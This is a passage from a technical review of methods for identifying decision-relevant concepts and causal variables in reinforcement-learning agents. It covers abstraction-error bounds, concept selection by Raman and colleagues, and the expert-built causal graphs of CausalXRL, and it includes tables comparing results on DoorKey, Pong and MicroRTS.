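States that look identical in terms of the chosen concepts form a group. The abstraction error ε is the largest distance between any two states in the same group. If ε is 0, the agent loses nothing by confusing them. In general, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

2ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount rate.

For example, suppose a DoorKey agent stands at the door with the key. If the door is open, the agent needs five more moves to reach the goal. If it is closed, the agent has to toggle it first and needs six. Toggling an open door closes it, and trying to move through a closed one wastes a step. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on the last move, the action values under the best policy are:

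| | Move forward | Toggle |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0.961 | 0.941 |
| Door closed | 0.941 | 0.951 |

The distance between the two states is only about 0.02, because the best policy quickly makes up for one wrong move. But an agent that can't tell the states apart may repeat the mistake forever. If it always moves forward, it gets stuck at a closed door, and if it always toggles, it keeps opening and closing the door without going through. So ignoring a small difference in action values can lose the agent nearly all of its return, which explains why the bound multiplies ε by such a large factor.

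This large factor makes the guarantee weak in practice. Here the bound would allow a loss of about 380, although no policy can lose more than 1. With γ = 0.99, ε would have to be below 0.00005 for the bound to be useful.

Raman and colleagues turn the choice of concepts into an optimization problem and prove that its solution has the smallest possible ε for a given number of concepts. If the estimated action values are wrong by at most δ, the resulting ε is at most 4δ above this minimum. However, the version they tested omits the proof's constraint that the most distant pairs of states be separated first, which they found too strict. It also adds a requirement that the concepts separate 75% of the pairs of states in which the original policy prefers different actions. The bound on the agent's loss still applies to whatever concepts this version selects, but the proof no longer guarantees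 that their ε is the smallest possible.

They compared the tested version with three simpler selection rules, one of them random, in five environments. Each rule could keep a quarter of the available concepts. When the agent knew the true value of each concept, the method achieved these rewards relative to the best of the simpler rules:

- CartPole, balancing a pole on a cart: 159% higher
- a simulator of blood-glucose control: 44% higher
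- a MiniGrid task with a key and a door: 28% higher
- Boxing, an Atari game: 5% higher
- Pong, another Atari game: lower

When neural networks had to recognize the concepts from images, the method also did well in Pong.

In the MiniGrid task, it kept 11 of 44 concepts. On average, these included three of the four concepts for the agent's direction, three for its position and one for whether the door was open. The simpler rules with a fixed criterion didn't select the direction concepts. An agent needs to know which way it faces, but facing a particular way is not a useful goal for an episode.

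Decision relevance also avoids one of the mediation score's problems. No variable can be a genuine mediator when the baseline policy is optimal, but even an optimal agent has to check whether the door is open before choosing an action. The weakness is that the program can only select from concepts listed by people or a language model, so it can't discover an important fact that nobody thought of.

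### Causal graphs over concepts from experts

CausalXRL, the tool that Zhang and colleagues tested with players of strategy games, relies even more on human judgment because people choose all its variables. They describe a procedure for making this choice:

1. Experts watch recorded episodes, including failures and rare events, and independently propose variables.
2. They compare overlapping or conflicting proposals and argue about them while looking at the same recordings.
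3. They vote on each variable, and each vote can count in proportion to the expert's confidence.
4. Programmers write a rule for extracting each accepted variable, then check it against experts' judgments of new recordings.

To be accepted, a variable must be observable, clearly defined, plausibly relevant to behaviour or outcomes, and not redundant. Experts judge relevance before anyone has measured an effect.

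A program then looks for causal arrows between the variables. For each ordered pair, it fits a statistical model that predicts changes in one variable from the current value of the other, while holding the remaining variables constant. It draws an arrow if the middle 95% of its effect estimates lie on the same side of zero. The data come from ordinary play, without any deliberate changes.

The arrows are causal only if the list of variables includes every important confounder. Zhang and colleagues assume that it does, and they add elapsed time to the list because many things change together as a game progresses. But their unit counts in MicroRTS leave out the units' positions. An enemy army close to the base could lead the agent to build defenders and also cause it to lose workers. The program might then draw an arrow from defenders to lost workers.

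*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in Pong, which arose even with access to the game's internal memory. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the two usually move at the same speed. The program produced a rule in which the ball's speed directly sets the paddle's movement, because this rule was simpler than the true one and nearly always fitted. The paper suggests deliberately changing the ball's speed to see whether the paddle's rule changes with it.

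Zhang and colleagues tested whether their graphs could predict the agent's next action. The table compares their accuracy with that of two simpler models.

| Environment | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

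CausalXRL predicted best in the three tasks with the most variables. This doesn't show that the arrows in its graph are causal, since a correlation can predict behaviour just as well. CausalXRL also predicts with sums of many decision trees, which are usually more accurate than a single tree. Comparing it with the same kind of model without the graph would show how much the graph contributes.

The speed advantage is clearer. Building the graph for MicroRTS-Lite took 0.5 seconds, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two standard methods. But some arrows depend on the chosen threshold. In one example, tightening it from 95% to 99% removed three arrows, including both between the agent's heavy and ranged units. Zhang and colleagues had used this pair elsewhere to illustrate a trade-off in the agent's strategy.

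### What only the mediation score combines

Of these criteria, only the mediation score combines a variable's link to success with how much more often a policy can make the variable true when trained to do so. Controllability doesn't measure the link to success, and decision relevance doesn't measure whether the agent can make the concept true. CausalXRL doesn't rank its variables by their effect on a single outcome.

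Interventional consistency comes closest, since its Z must respond to the agent's actions and affect the return. But it accounts only for how Z responds to small random changes. The mediation score can identify a goal that the current policy rarely reaches, because policy b can learn a long sequence of new actions.

The newer methods have other advantages. Kekić and colleagues use randomized changes that can expose a confounder, and their method handles continuous movement. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues start from images instead of a grid encoding that marks an open door directly. Raman and colleagues can select dozens of variables at once and put a limit, though possibly a loose one, on how much the agent loses by ignoring the rest. The variables in their method and in CausalXRL have names from the start, so nobody has to work out afterwards whether one represents the key or the door.

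None of these papers compares its method with the mediation score on the same task, so their results don't show which method would find the most useful variable in DoorKey.

| Method | Criterion | Variables | Interventions | Largest task tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation score (Herlau and Larsen) | Outcome gap times rise in probability | One, learned | Choice of policy, but Z itself is never set | DoorKey, 5 × 5 |
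| Interventional consistency (Kekić and colleagues) | A small model responds to perturbations as the full system does | One, learned | Random changes to actions | Simulated table tennis with a four-joint arm |
| Controllability (Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues) | An action changes the variable compared with doing nothing | Several, learned from images | Single actions | DoorKey, 8 × 8 |
| Decision relevance (Raman and colleagues) | Grouped states have similar action values | Selected from a given list | None for the selection | Pong, with 228 candidate concepts |
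| CausalXRL (Zhang and colleagues) | Experts' judgment for variables, estimated effects for arrows | Given by experts | None for learning the graph | MicroRTS on a 16 × 16 map |
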